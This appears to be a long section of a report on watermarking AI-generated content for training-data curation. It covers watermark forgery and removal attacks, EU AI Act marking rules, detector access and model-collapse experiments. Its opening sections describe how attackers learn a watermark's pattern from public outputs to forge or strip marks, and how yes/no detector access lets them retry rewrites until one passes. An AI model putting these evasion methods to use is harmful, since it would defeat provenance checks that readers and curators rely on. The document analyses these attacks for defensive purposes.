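A watermark that survives small edits also survives small edits that change the meaning. If someone adds "not" to the main sentence of a 200-token marked passage, the text makes the opposite claim, but its watermark score hardly changes. The provider's model then appears to have written something it never wrote. This could embarrass the provider, but it does little harm to a training set, since nearly all the text is still synthetic and the filter correctly flags it.

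Forgery is a danger for curators because it can put a watermark on text that a person wrote. A detector's false positive rate applies only to people who write without knowing the watermark's pattern, so a low rate doesn't protect against someone who has learned part of it. Jovanović and colleagues showed that an outsider could learn enough from a model's public answers to forge the watermark, for less than $50 in fees.

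More than 80 percent of their forged texts, which averaged about 450 tokens, both read well and passed a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. When they reworded existing unmarked text to carry the watermark, at least 74 percent of attempts succeeded. These figures are for green-list schemes on fairly small open models. Tamim and Khan cite later research that extended forgery and removal to SynthID-Text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose an attack that adapts its strategy as it generates text in *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026).

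### Who would gain from forgery

A rival developer might want to forge watermarks on good human writing so that a competitor's filter removes it from the training set. This would be hard on a large scale because the rival cannot add a watermark to other people's websites. It could only publish marked copies elsewhere, and the originals would still pass the filter. Even if the rival got a million human pages removed from a crawl of 3 billion, the loss would be 0.03 percent. A small language or specialist subject, with perhaps 50,000 good pages in total, would be much more vulnerable.

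Marked copies of human work could do more harm if the curator removes duplicates before testing for watermarks. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recent of several near-identical documents. Under that rule, a newer marked copy could replace the human original, and the watermark filter would then discard the copy. Testing for marks first prevents this. Images are probably more exposed than text, because forging a mark changes much of a text's wording but leaves a picture looking the same.

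Authors who want to keep their work out of training sets have an easier task, since they control their own pages. They would not need to forge a watermark, because a chatbot's rewrite of their text would carry a genuine one. But this works only if the curator deletes marked pages. Readers or search engines that check for watermarks might also treat the work as machine-written. If many novelists or illustrators did this anyway, the filter would remove some of the most distinctive human work from the training set.

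### Defences and their costs

Basing the seed on more tokens makes a text watermark harder to forge. In Jovanović and colleagues' tests, forgery succeeded 54 to 77 percent of the time against the scheme that sums three preceding tokens, compared with 81 to 87 percent against SelfHash. But ordinary paraphrasing removed the three-token scheme's mark 71 to 92 percent of the time, compared with at most 3 percent for SelfHash.

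Jovanović and colleagues argue that this trade-off is not real, because an attacker who has learned the pattern can use it to remove marks as well as forge them. Using the learned pattern, they raised the removal rate for SelfHash on long texts from almost zero to more than 80 percent. SelfHash therefore has little advantage against attackers, but it keeps its full advantage against ordinary users, who don't know the pattern. Those users' edits are a bigger threat to a curator than forgers are.

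Providers can switch among several keys to make forgery harder, though Jovanović and colleagues report successful forgeries against a system that did so. Extra keys also cause more false alarms for the curator. Keeping the detector private helps somewhat. Forgeries in the main experiments succeeded without access to it, but forgers who could check their attempts and keep the best of five succeeded almost every time. Curators can use a private detector only if the provider approves them individually or runs the tests for them.

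A provider could also keep a record of everything its model writes and check suspicious text against that record. A forged text would have no match. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports that such a search did at least as well as watermark detection on machine paraphrases, but worse on excerpts inside human documents. The provider would have to store its answers to every user, including private ones, and search them each time a curator asked.

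Most recent image watermarking schemes lack a secret key, and Gesny and Giboulot propose adding one. The key determines where the message sits in the signal, and random filler hides its position. More filler makes the key harder to work out but leaves less room for the message. The design does not stop an attacker from fooling the decoder's neural network with tiny changes to a picture, which Gesny and Giboulot treat as a separate problem.

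Curators can limit the damage from forgery without help from providers. If a web archive holds the same text from before the provider began watermarking, the mark on the newer copy must be a forgery or a false alarm. Curators can also give marked pages less weight instead of deleting them, so that they lose only part of a page's value when a forgery succeeds.

### Human drafts polished by a chatbot

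Many pages with genuine watermarks are only partly synthetic. A person might write a draft, ask a chatbot to improve it, and post the result, which carries the watermark even though the facts and the argument may be entirely the person's own. Delbianco and colleagues stress that a detector tests for one provider's mark, not whether a person or a machine was the author.

The result also depends heavily on the length of the text. Suppose, as in the earlier green-list example, that 40 percent of the words a model chooses are green, compared with 25 percent of a person's. The expected z-scores are:

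| Length of text | Model chose 20% of the words | Model chose 40% | Model chose all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.2 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| 5,000 tokens | 4.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |

At a threshold of z = 4, a 5,000-token essay polished by a model counts as synthetic if the model chose a fifth of its words, but a 1,000-token essay with the same share of model-chosen words counts as human. A filter that deletes everything above the threshold would therefore remove long, lightly polished essays and keep short ones that were polished more heavily.

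A curator could use the score to estimate the share of words that came from the model. In this example, the estimate would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points for a 1,000-token text and 20 points for a 200-token one. It would also tend to be too low for polished text, because the model has less choice when editing an author's draft than when writing freely.

Even a perfect estimate would not settle whether to keep the page. A nurse's account of a night shift, thoroughly reworded by a chatbot, could carry as strong a mark as an article the same chatbot wrote from a one-line prompt. Both pages are a problem if the curator is worried that models will lose unusual words and styles. But if the worry is that models will stop learning new facts about the world, the training set needs pages like the nurse's account.

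Trained detectors have similar trouble with mixed authorship. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors, each set to flag 1 percent of untouched human documents. After the human documents were paraphrased, Binoculars flagged 14 percent of them and another detector flagged 20 percent. Three of the nine still flagged 1 percent or less. Whether the extra flags are mistakes depends on whether "human" describes the source of the ideas or the source of the wording.

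In the reverse case, a person rewords a chatbot's article from beginning to end. The result may have no detectable mark, although the selection of facts and the order of the argument still come from the model. Some text polished by AI may also have no mark, because the European Union's AI Act exempts systems that assist with standard editing and do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Whether a polished draft carries a watermark can therefore depend on how the system's provider applies that exemption.

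## The European marking rule, and how much content carries a mark a curator can read

The exemption for standard editing comes from Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The article requires companies that offer generative AI in Europe to mark its output in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to detect the marks. It took effect on 2 August 2026. The rule could help curators more than any improvement in watermarks, because it pushes many providers to start marking at the same time. But lawmakers wrote it to protect readers from deception, and it leaves out several kinds of content that curators care about.

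### What providers must mark

Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it in Europe under its own name. Organisations that use the system to publish deepfakes or certain news texts have a separate duty to label them visibly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that companies based outside Europe must also comply if they offer a system in Europe or if people use its output there. Output that reaches Europe by a route the company could not foresee does not by itself oblige the company to comply. A web crawl takes in pages from everywhere, so it will include text from systems the rule does not cover.

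The rule applies to text, images, audio and video, including content that mixes human and machine work. It exempts standard editing, other changes that do not substantially alter the user's material, and some police uses. The guidelines also exclude some kinds of output from the rule.

| Output | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|
| Article written from a prompt | Yes |
| Summary, or a rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
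| Grammar correction and light polishing | No |
| Translation | No |
| Transcript of a conversation | No |
| Source code, including its comments | No |
| Image captions and alt-text | No |
| Photograph with an object added or removed, if that changes its meaning | Yes |
| Black-and-white photograph converted to colour | No |

These exemptions make sense if the aim is to prevent deception, since few people feel deceived by a translated manual. But they make it harder to keep synthetic and human training data apart. Google created its 2011 watermark solely because of machine translation, which still supplies much of the text in small languages. Developers of image models often use alt-text, the short descriptions that websites attach to pictures for blind readers, as training captions. Source code, which can carry only a weak watermark anyway, is also exempt.

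The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The court will probably need to decide where polishing ends and rewriting begins, because the guidelines leave that to a case-by-case judgement about meaning, style and intent.

An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems already on the market extra time to comply. It appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the rule took effect. Systems launched before 2 August had until 2 December 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Almost every page in a 2026 crawl therefore dates from before the rule applied to all providers. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and notes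 that nobody has to go back and label content published before the rule applied.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not name a method of marking. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still obey the law and find its own way to prove that it does.

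Images, audio, video and text inside a file need at least two layers of marking: signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Text without a file around it, such as a chatbot's answer, needs only the watermark because it cannot carry metadata. The Code counts an HTML file as a container that can hold metadata, but text extraction discards the container and its metadata, so the distinction hardly matters to a curator of web text.

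The Code does not require a watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens. Its drafters chose this threshold because current methods can mark text of that length with "at least a basic level of reliability", and they expect it to fall. Product reviews, comments and short forum replies, where even marked text is hard to detect, may therefore never carry a watermark.

The Code also sets no maximum error rate for detectors. Providers commit to measuring how often their detectors fail on content of different lengths and kinds, and after edits such as cropping, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. They can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They must show the documentation to the authorities on request, but the Code does not oblige them to publish it. A curator may therefore be unable to find out how many human-written pages a detector would wrongly flag.

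The duties on detectors are more useful. Signatories must offer a detector free of charge, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may bill heavy users if its detector is expensive to run. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still recognize the old marks, which helps with crawls that span several years. If a provider goes out of business, it hands the detector to the authorities, and a curator could then be unable to read marks that are still on the web.

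Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can choose among several designs:

- a standard way to send a query to the right provider's detector and read the answer
- a public "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a detector that several providers run jointly
- another arrangement that works about as well

A signpost would help curators most, since they could run one relevant test on each page instead of one for every provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the second draft went further and required a publicly readable watermark in all images, audio and video. The final version includes this watermark only as an option for making detectors interoperable. If the public mark had been mandatory, anyone could have filtered an image collection without asking a provider's permission.

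### Preserved marks, open models and training data

The Code's rules on preserving marks cover metadata. A signatory's system should keep any metadata it recognizes in a file that a user uploads, and its terms of use must forbid people from deliberately removing it. Signatories may not offer tools for stripping marks. Online platforms are only "encouraged" to keep metadata. Slaughter and May, a law firm, writes that the Code offers limited comfort about what happens once content circulates online. The Code has no matching commitment for text watermarks. A chatbot that rewrites an answer from another company's chatbot does not have to keep the original watermark, although its own may replace it.

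The Code is weaker on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, than its first draft was. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, that draft suggested that developers train such models so that the weights themselves produce the mark. The final text only encourages marking at the level of the model. This matters because a person who runs a model at home can use software that draws tokens without a watermark. A mark in the weights would survive that, though further training might weaken it. A company that builds a product on an open model and offers it in Europe still has to mark what the product generates.

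Neither the provider section of the Code nor the guidelines' account of Article 50(2) mentions filtering training sets. The European Commission lists the groups the marking rule should benefit, among them researchers, news media, search engines and rightsholders. Developers who assemble training data are not on the list, though the list is open-ended.

Some curators could still qualify for the free, unlimited checks that the Code provides for independent researchers and for educational and research institutions. A university group preparing an open training set has a good claim to qualify, and so, plausibly, does a nonprofit such as the Allen Institute, which built Olmo 3. A commercial developer filtering data for its next product would find it much harder to qualify. Even a research group might not get unlimited checks in practice, because the Code also encourages providers to limit the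 rate of requests as a defence against attacks.

### Who has signed, and who marks text

By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had listed 103 signatories to the provider section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The number of signatories is a poor measure of coverage because it includes Lufthansa, a Barcelona public authority and many small companies, while a handful of chatbots probably produce most of the synthetic text on the web.

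Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models wherever it offers them, including outside Europe and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This makes the watermark far more useful to a curator than one applied only to European users, because crawled text rarely shows where its author was. Anthropic also goes beyond the guidelines by marking all text these models generate, including translations. For files such as PNG and JPEG images, Claude attaches signed metadata.

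Google has watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID-Text since 2024. OpenAI and Meta have committed, by signing, to watermark text longer than 200 tokens, but a curator cannot learn from their signatures which of their models already do so, or how. OpenAI used to fear losing customers to competitors that did not watermark. That should be less of a concern under a law that also applies to those competitors, though customers can still turn to open models.

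Rules outside Europe help less with text. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of generated content and hidden labels in file metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free public detector, but it does not cover text. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European rule. A curator of web text would gain little from either law, except where a Chinese site's visible label survives text extraction.

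### Which detectors a curator can run

Signed metadata is the easiest mark to check. It follows an open standard, so anyone can write or download software to read it and run that software on a billion files. Anthropic offers a free tool for this, though it does not check text. *Check if a file was made with Claude* explains that the file never leaves the user's device. Metadata is also the mark most likely to be missing by the time a crawler collects the file.

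Watermarks last longer, but a curator can read them only with the provider's cooperation. On 6 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to anyone who signs in, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Users can upload an image, video or audio file in any of 20 formats to check for the SynthID watermark. The site recognizes media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company.

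A detector shared by four companies helps curators, who would otherwise need four separate tests. Other companies may join. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple and the voice company ElevenLabs as Google's partners in its work on AI transparency, though neither is among the four that the site lists.

But the website is built for people checking one suspicious picture. It sets daily limits, and its terms forbid bulk checking by software. Rijo reports that people make about a million SynthID checks a day across Google's products. Even without the website's restrictions, a curator who matched that total would need 1,000 days to check a billion images.

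The site's answers about images are also limited to whether it detected a watermark. It gives no score that a curator could use to reduce an image's weight in training. Nor does it give a false positive rate, because Google's published tests cover only SynthID-O. According to the site's guidance, the detector in very rare cases reports a watermark in files that never had one.

| Mark | Who can check it | Can a curator check in bulk? |
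|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata in files | Anyone | Yes |
| SynthID in images, video and audio | Anyone who signs in to Google's site | No, the terms forbid it |
| OpenAI's image marks, on OpenAI's own site | Anyone | No, the site took one image at a time at launch |
| Claude's text watermark | Organisations that Anthropic approves | Only by arrangement |

The OpenAI entry is based on a report by TechYes, which also notes that the site initially covered only OpenAI's own images. Such a tool is enough for a small study like Ali's, but not for cleaning a training set.

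The public has even less access to detectors for text. Google's site does not accept text files. Anthropic gives its text detector to approved regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups, and to selected businesses that have to check the marks on their own Claude output. A rival developer that wants to remove Claude's writing from a crawl fits none of these categories. The Code permits such restrictions for text only while text detectors remain less reliable than image detectors, and only until better ones become standard.

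Every provider can run its own detector on its training data, as Google planned to do in 2011. Providers would still miss text generated by other providers' models unless they agreed to exchange detection results, and the February 2027 deadline for interoperable detectors might make such an agreement easier. Small developers and academic groups have no marks of their own, so they depend entirely on access to other companies' detectors.

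### What stays unmarked

The largest gap is text published before the rule took effect. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of web pages contained model text in August 2026, the month it took effect. Most of that text came from systems that added no watermark, and nobody can add one to pages already online.

The rule can change this only slowly, as a rough projection shows. Suppose the synthetic share keeps growing by 8 percentage points a year, older synthetic pages stay online unmarked, and every synthetic page added after August 2026 carries a mark the curator can read.

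| Date | Synthetic share of web pages | Share of synthetic pages with a readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 27% | 10% |
| August 2027 | 32% | 25% |
| August 2028 | 40% | 40% |

Pages also disappear, and new synthetic pages replace some of the old ones, so coverage could rise faster than the table shows. Gemini's earlier watermark adds a little more coverage. But the assumption that every new page has a readable mark is far too generous, and it probably overstates coverage by more than those two factors raise it. A curator who collects only new pages would find marks on a larger share of the synthetic pages than one who takes a whole crawl, because the collection would include fewer old, unmarked pages.

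The 24 percent estimate is also imperfect for this purpose because it includes some polished human pages that the rule exempts. Its correction for the detector's errors depends on the quality of the samples used to make it. The estimate covers both old and new pages in a crawl, so the share among newly written pages could well be higher.

Comparable estimates for images are harder to find. Google's own count, which Rijo cites, was more than 100 billion marked images and videos by May 2026. That count doesn't show what share of web images are marked, because many of the images it includes were never published on the web, and it doesn't measure how many unmarked images other generators produced. To estimate the share, researchers would need a random sample of web images and a detector that works on every generator's output, with or without a watermark.

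However well the rule works, models that people run privately will remain a gap. An individual who uses an open model for a personal blog has no duty to mark the posts, and the company that released the model may not control the software that samples the tokens. Spammers who want to avoid a mark also have a reason to choose such a model. If many do, the unmarked synthetic text in a crawl will be worse, on average, than the marked text that the filter removes.

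The remaining gaps come from the rule's own limits: short text, translations, code, captions, and systems that nobody offers in Europe. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as xAI and Midjourney, still have the same legal duty as OpenAI if they offer their systems in Europe, and they may mark their output without having signed. But a curator cannot count on them to keep the Code's promises about free detectors and interoperability.

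### The case for and against open detectors

The European Commission's guidelines call for detection to rest on public industry standards that any third party can implement, ideally with software that runs on the user's own device. Providers may rely on their own detectors only until such standards exist. Public detectors that run locally would let curators test a whole crawl on their own machines instead of sending billions of pages to other companies. Outsiders could also use them to measure error rates. Without a public detector, Desyatirikov had to run elaborate experiments just to find signs of Claude's watermark.

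The technology does not yet allow a secure detector for text watermarks that anyone can download. The program would have to contain the watermark's key, which a forger could use to put the mark on human writing. Providers could instead keep the key on their own servers and answer queries, as Google does for images. The Code allows this, and it also allows providers to protect a detector where uncontrolled access would weaken the marks.

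Even a detector that returns only yes or no helps people who want to remove a mark. If a paraphrasing tool removes a watermark in 30 percent of attempts, someone who rewrites a text once without a detector has a 30 percent chance of success and cannot tell whether it worked. With a detector, the same person can make five rewrites and keep any that the detector does not flag. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 83 percent of the time. Forgers benefit in the same way, as Jovanović and colleagues' tests showed.

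This objection matters less for training data than for a school or a court, because probably few people who publish synthetic pages would test them against a detector until they pass. A curator with access to several large providers' detectors would very likely catch far more synthetic text than the extra evasion would let through.

Providers may also have a commercial reason to refuse to offer a bulk detector. The same tool that lets a curator remove a strong model's writing could let a rival collect it as free training material.

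A provider could serve curators without opening its detector to everyone by scanning a public archive such as Common Crawl and publishing a list of the flagged pages. Attackers could learn from the list only by posting their texts, waiting for the next crawl and checking the results, which would take weeks instead of seconds. The provider would run the scan once, and every curator could use the result. Website owners could also see any mistakes in the list and dispute them.

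A provider could limit the kind of query instead of the number. A curator submits billions of different pages once each, while someone trying to remove or forge a mark submits many versions of the same text, so a service could allow the first pattern and block the second. It would need some record of earlier queries. The European Commission's Code requires providers to delete submitted content immediately, but lets them keep minimal data for a limited time to prevent abuse. Google's site already stores a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. A similar fingerprint for text could expose someone who tries 50 rewrites in an afternoon, but not someone who tries one a day.

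## Experiments on training with unseparated, accumulated and filtered synthetic data

Even if every provider obeys the European rule, most synthetic pages in a web crawl will have no readable mark for some years. Curators therefore need to know how much harm those pages do in a training set. Experimental results differ widely, mainly because some experiments keep human data in the training set and others discard it.

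Most of these experiments measure harm by *perplexity*, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting human text it has not seen. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

### Training only on the previous model's output

The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small pretrained open model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. This cut its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate a new one, and continued this way for nine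 generations. They ran the whole sequence five times.

Performance fell when no human text stayed in the training data, but the size of the drop is unclear. The paper puts the loss at "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which does not fit a starting perplexity of 34. A rise from 20 to 28 would be 40 percent, which agrees with one reading of the chart in an earlier version of the paper. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) saw perplexity in that chart rise, fall back a little and settle 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's.

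Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on text generated by the previous one, and the output became much stranger over the generations. Given a passage about English church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Later models mostly generated text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but they also generated some to which it assigned a very low probability. When the researchers penalized repeated phrases, perplexity doubled.

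In a second set of runs, the training data at each generation included a random 10 percent of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. These models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the human text may not fully explain the smaller decline. The result is still encouraging for a curator who can keep even a modest amount of text known to be human.

No developer trains a new model only on its predecessor's output, and human-written web text remains available after each model is finished. The experiment also used fine-tuning, whereas developers building a new model train it from scratch on trillions of tokens.

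### How the models choose their words

Shumailov and colleagues generated text by *beam search*, which keeps several candidate continuations and outputs the one that is most probable as a whole, whereas chatbots normally draw each token at random. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested how much the choice of method matters. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a newer open model with 360 million parameters, on WikiText-2, then trained nine more generations on synthetic continuations alone.

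| How the model chose tokens | GPT-2 perplexity, first and last generation | SmolLM2 perplexity, first and last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token every time | 29 → 83 | 13 → 90 |
| Beam search | 29 → 78 | 13 → 89 |
| Random draw from all tokens | 29 → 59 | 13 → 15 |
| Random draw, tilted slightly towards likely tokens | 29 → 45 | 13 → 24 |
| Random draw from the 50 likeliest tokens | 29 → 48 | 13 → 19 |

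Beam search makes collapse unusually severe. It was among the worst generation methods for both SmolLM2 and GPT-2, and the most famous evidence for collapse comes from text generated this way. With plain random sampling, SmolLM2 was only about 10 percent worse after nine generations without any human continuations. GPT-2 did much worse with the same method and drifted into incoherent text, so a better model probably degrades less when trained on its own output.

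*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one kind of rapid collapse to the random seed setting in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. If a researcher sets one fixed seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same positions, so unrelated texts start to share phrases. The next model learns those phrases, and if the researcher reuses the seed, the same random numbers make those phrases more likely again.

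Liu and Han fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own texts per generation. When they used the same random seed throughout, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98 to 15 percent in three generations. With a new seed each generation, it ended at 95 percent, and with a separate seed for every text, it stayed above 99 percent. They also found signs of seed reuse in data released with a peer-reviewed study of collapse in the much larger Gemma-2-27B. Seed reuse cannot explain the result of Shumailov and colleagues, who used beam search, which draws no random numbers.

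Liu and Han tested eight models and found that fixing the seeds did not make recursive training safe. Five models still drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three generations, although their vocabulary stayed varied. Curators therefore have reason to be wary of any study that measures collapse by variety alone.

### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old training data with adding to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories containing 470 million tokens. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size. The next model trained either on only the new stories or on the original stories plus all the synthetic ones so far. In the second case, a quarter of the fourth model's training data was original.

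The paper gives its results as *cross-entropy loss*, the natural logarithm of perplexity. Converted, they are:

| Model | First model | Fourth model, data replaced | Fourth model, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 7.8 | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 6.7 | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 5.5 | 9.3 | 4.9 |

Accumulation prevented the damage in every case. Dataset size does not explain this, because when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained the fourth GPT-2 model on four times as much purely synthetic text, its perplexity was still 8.8.

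The slight improvement over the first model is harder to interpret, because the fourth model in the accumulation runs trained for four times as long. Another of their tests suggests that the extra training matters more than the synthetic stories. They trained GPT-2 on a fifth of TinyStories and got a perplexity of 12.9. After three rounds of accumulation, perplexity fell to 9.8, but a model trained on the same fifth three times, with no synthetic stories, reached 7.3.

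This is the closest the study comes to testing filtering. In that example, removing every synthetic story and using the training time for more passes over the original stories would have produced a better model. The advantage might be smaller for a large developer, whose models are less undertrained than these were.

The "original" data is itself synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. The stories' vocabulary is deliberately small, so they contain few of the rare words and facts that recursive training tends to lose first.

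Accumulating data worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image generators on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces. When they replaced the data, the generators eventually produced almost the same face every time. When they accumulated it, error still rose, but much more slowly, and the pictures kept the main kinds of variation while losing details such as glasses and accessories. The last model could still reproduce glasses when shown a photograph of someone wearing them, but it no longer generated them unprompted. In a third test, with a model that generates molecular shapes, accumulation kept error roughly level for eight rounds.

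### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Researchers have disagreed about whether the same chart shows model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The study reported this as collapse because the model got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same chart as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error stopped growing.

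Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight meanings of "model collapse" across 28 papers. Some refer to an increase in average error, which may be of any size, catastrophic or unlimited. Others refer to changes in what the model can produce, such as a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases or the appearance of things that never occurred in the original data. The last concerns how much a model gains from more data.

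They then asked which experiments resemble how large developers work. In their view, a realistic test should have growing datasets and computing power, improving data quality, and synthetic text that accumulates alongside human text, with the human share falling over time. By these criteria, most of the alarming results come from unrealistic set-ups. They predict that average error will not explode but that models will lose some rare cases, though they do not know how many or how fast.

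Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that total collapse can take an extremely long time. In a toy model like the "heron" example, the number of generations before only one word is left grows with the size of the dataset. With a dataset as large as the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse begin. A single rare word can disappear far sooner, and the researchers accept that this loss matters more.

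Their prediction seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though it is not independent of the accumulation study, which Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on. It is also less reassuring for curators than the paper's title suggests. One of the realistic conditions it assumes is that data quality keeps rising, partly because developers keep improving their filters, so the prediction is little evidence that filtering is unnecessary.

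Drayson and colleagues also cast doubt on accumulation, because when they limited the size of the training set, mixing in synthetic text from older generations made no significant difference compared with using only the latest generation's text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the dataset grow without limit, so every model saw all the original stories. Real developers have a fixed budget and train on a sample of the accumulated data. If synthetic pages make up more of that sample each year, the model sees less human text even though nobody has deleted any.

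### New human text

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) argue in *From Collapse to Improvement* that accumulation keeps error from growing without bound but cannot make later models better than the first. They reason that the old human data contains nothing new, and the synthetic data can only repeat what the first model learned from it. They support their claim that improvement requires fresh human data with a mathematical argument and a small experiment.

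Bakshi and Chakraborty used a GPT-2-style model and Wikipedia's plot summaries of about 34,000 films, with 500 set aside for testing. They trained the first model on 1,000 human-written plots, then tried four ways of continuing and repeated each ten times.

| Method | Training data in round t |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 1,000 × t synthetic plots |
| Accumulation | The original 1,000 plots, plus 1,000 synthetic ones added each round |
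| Fixed human share | 1,000 + 200 × t plots, with a constant share of new human ones |
| Falling human share | 1,000 new human plots, plus 200 × t synthetic ones |

Perplexity rose catastrophically with synthetic plots alone. With accumulation, the models got neither much worse nor any better, as the argument predicts.

The other two results are unclear. The paper first reports that the falling-share models did not improve, then that they did, and it gives no result for the fixed-share models. The second statement was most likely meant to describe the fixed-share models.

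The paper also describes the fixed share inconsistently. By the recipe, three quarters of the plots in each round are new human ones, but the paper gives the real share (α) as 0.25. If three quarters are human, the model in round 2 already trains on 1,050 new human plots, more than the first model had, so any improvement may come from having more human text. If only a quarter are human, the models would not pass 1,000 human plots until after round 15, so an earlier improvement would suggest that the synthetic plots helped. Three quarters is the safer reading because the recipe is more specific than the label.

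The runs in which the human share of the data falls may be the most useful to a curator. The amount of human text stays the same each round while synthetic text grows, reaching half of the data by round 5. If perplexity did stay about level in those runs, filtering out all the synthetic text would have helped very little in this test. But the models are tiny and trained on one narrow kind of writing, and perplexity averages over every word, so a model could forget a few unusual plots without much change in its score.

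### Giving suspicious text less weight

In all of these experiments the researchers knew which texts were synthetic. Drayson and colleagues also tested the situation a curator actually faces, in which nobody has labelled the data. They trained a detector on human text from ten subject areas and output from 27 language models, then used it to decide how often each text should appear in the next training set:

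1. The detector estimates the probability q that a text is machine-written.
2. The text gets a weight of (1 − q)^b, where b is at least 1. A higher b penalizes suspicious texts more.
3. Software divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which turns it into a probability of selection.
4. Software draws texts at random with those probabilities until it has 1.5 times as many as it started with. It can draw the same text again, up to ten times.

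To see how this differs from deleting every suspicious text, suppose a pool holds 500 human and 500 synthetic texts. The detector gives q = 0.2 to texts it classifies as human and q = 0.9 to texts it classifies as synthetic, and it misclassifies 50 texts of each kind.

| Method | Human share of the result | Misjudged human texts that survive, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 50% | 50 |
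| Weighting with b = 1 | 81% | about 14 |
| Weighting with b = 2 | 89% | about 2 |
| Delete everything with q above 0.5 | 90% | 0 |

Strongly down-weighting text that the detector flags as synthetic is almost the same as deleting it. Gentle down-weighting leaves more synthetic text in the training data, but it also keeps part of the human writing that the detector misclassifies. That could be worthwhile if the misclassified writing is mostly unusual prose.

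Drayson and colleagues then ran nine generations of training on mixed data and compared the final models with ones trained on the whole unweighted pool. Weighting lowered perplexity in every case:

| Model and sampling method | One third of the pool human | Half of the pool human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 50 likeliest tokens | −7.3% | −4.5% |
| GPT-2, all tokens | −7.4% | −25.7% |
| SmolLM2, 50 likeliest tokens | −3.6% | −2.5% |
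| SmolLM2, tilted towards likely tokens | −3.1% | −1.5% |

Apart from one outlier, these gains are a few percent, and they are larger where human text is scarcer. SmolLM2's text was also less repetitive, scoring 6 to 20 percent higher for variety. But when sampling was weighted towards likely tokens, a standard measure of the text's similarity to human writing fell by 10 to 13 percent in two of three tests.

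These figures cover the two smaller models. In the published version of their study, Drayson and colleagues extend the method to four models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters and report that it prevented collapse in all of them.

In Drayson and colleagues' most surprising result, weighting a pool that was half human produced better models than training on the human texts alone, which is what a perfect filter would leave. They conclude that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. That may be right, but the weighted training set was also three times as large as the human one, counting repeats. If each model made a single pass over its data, as in the study's other runs, the weighted models trained three times as long and repeated many human texts. The TinyStories results show how much such repetition can help a small model, so a fair test would train the human-only models for just as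 long.

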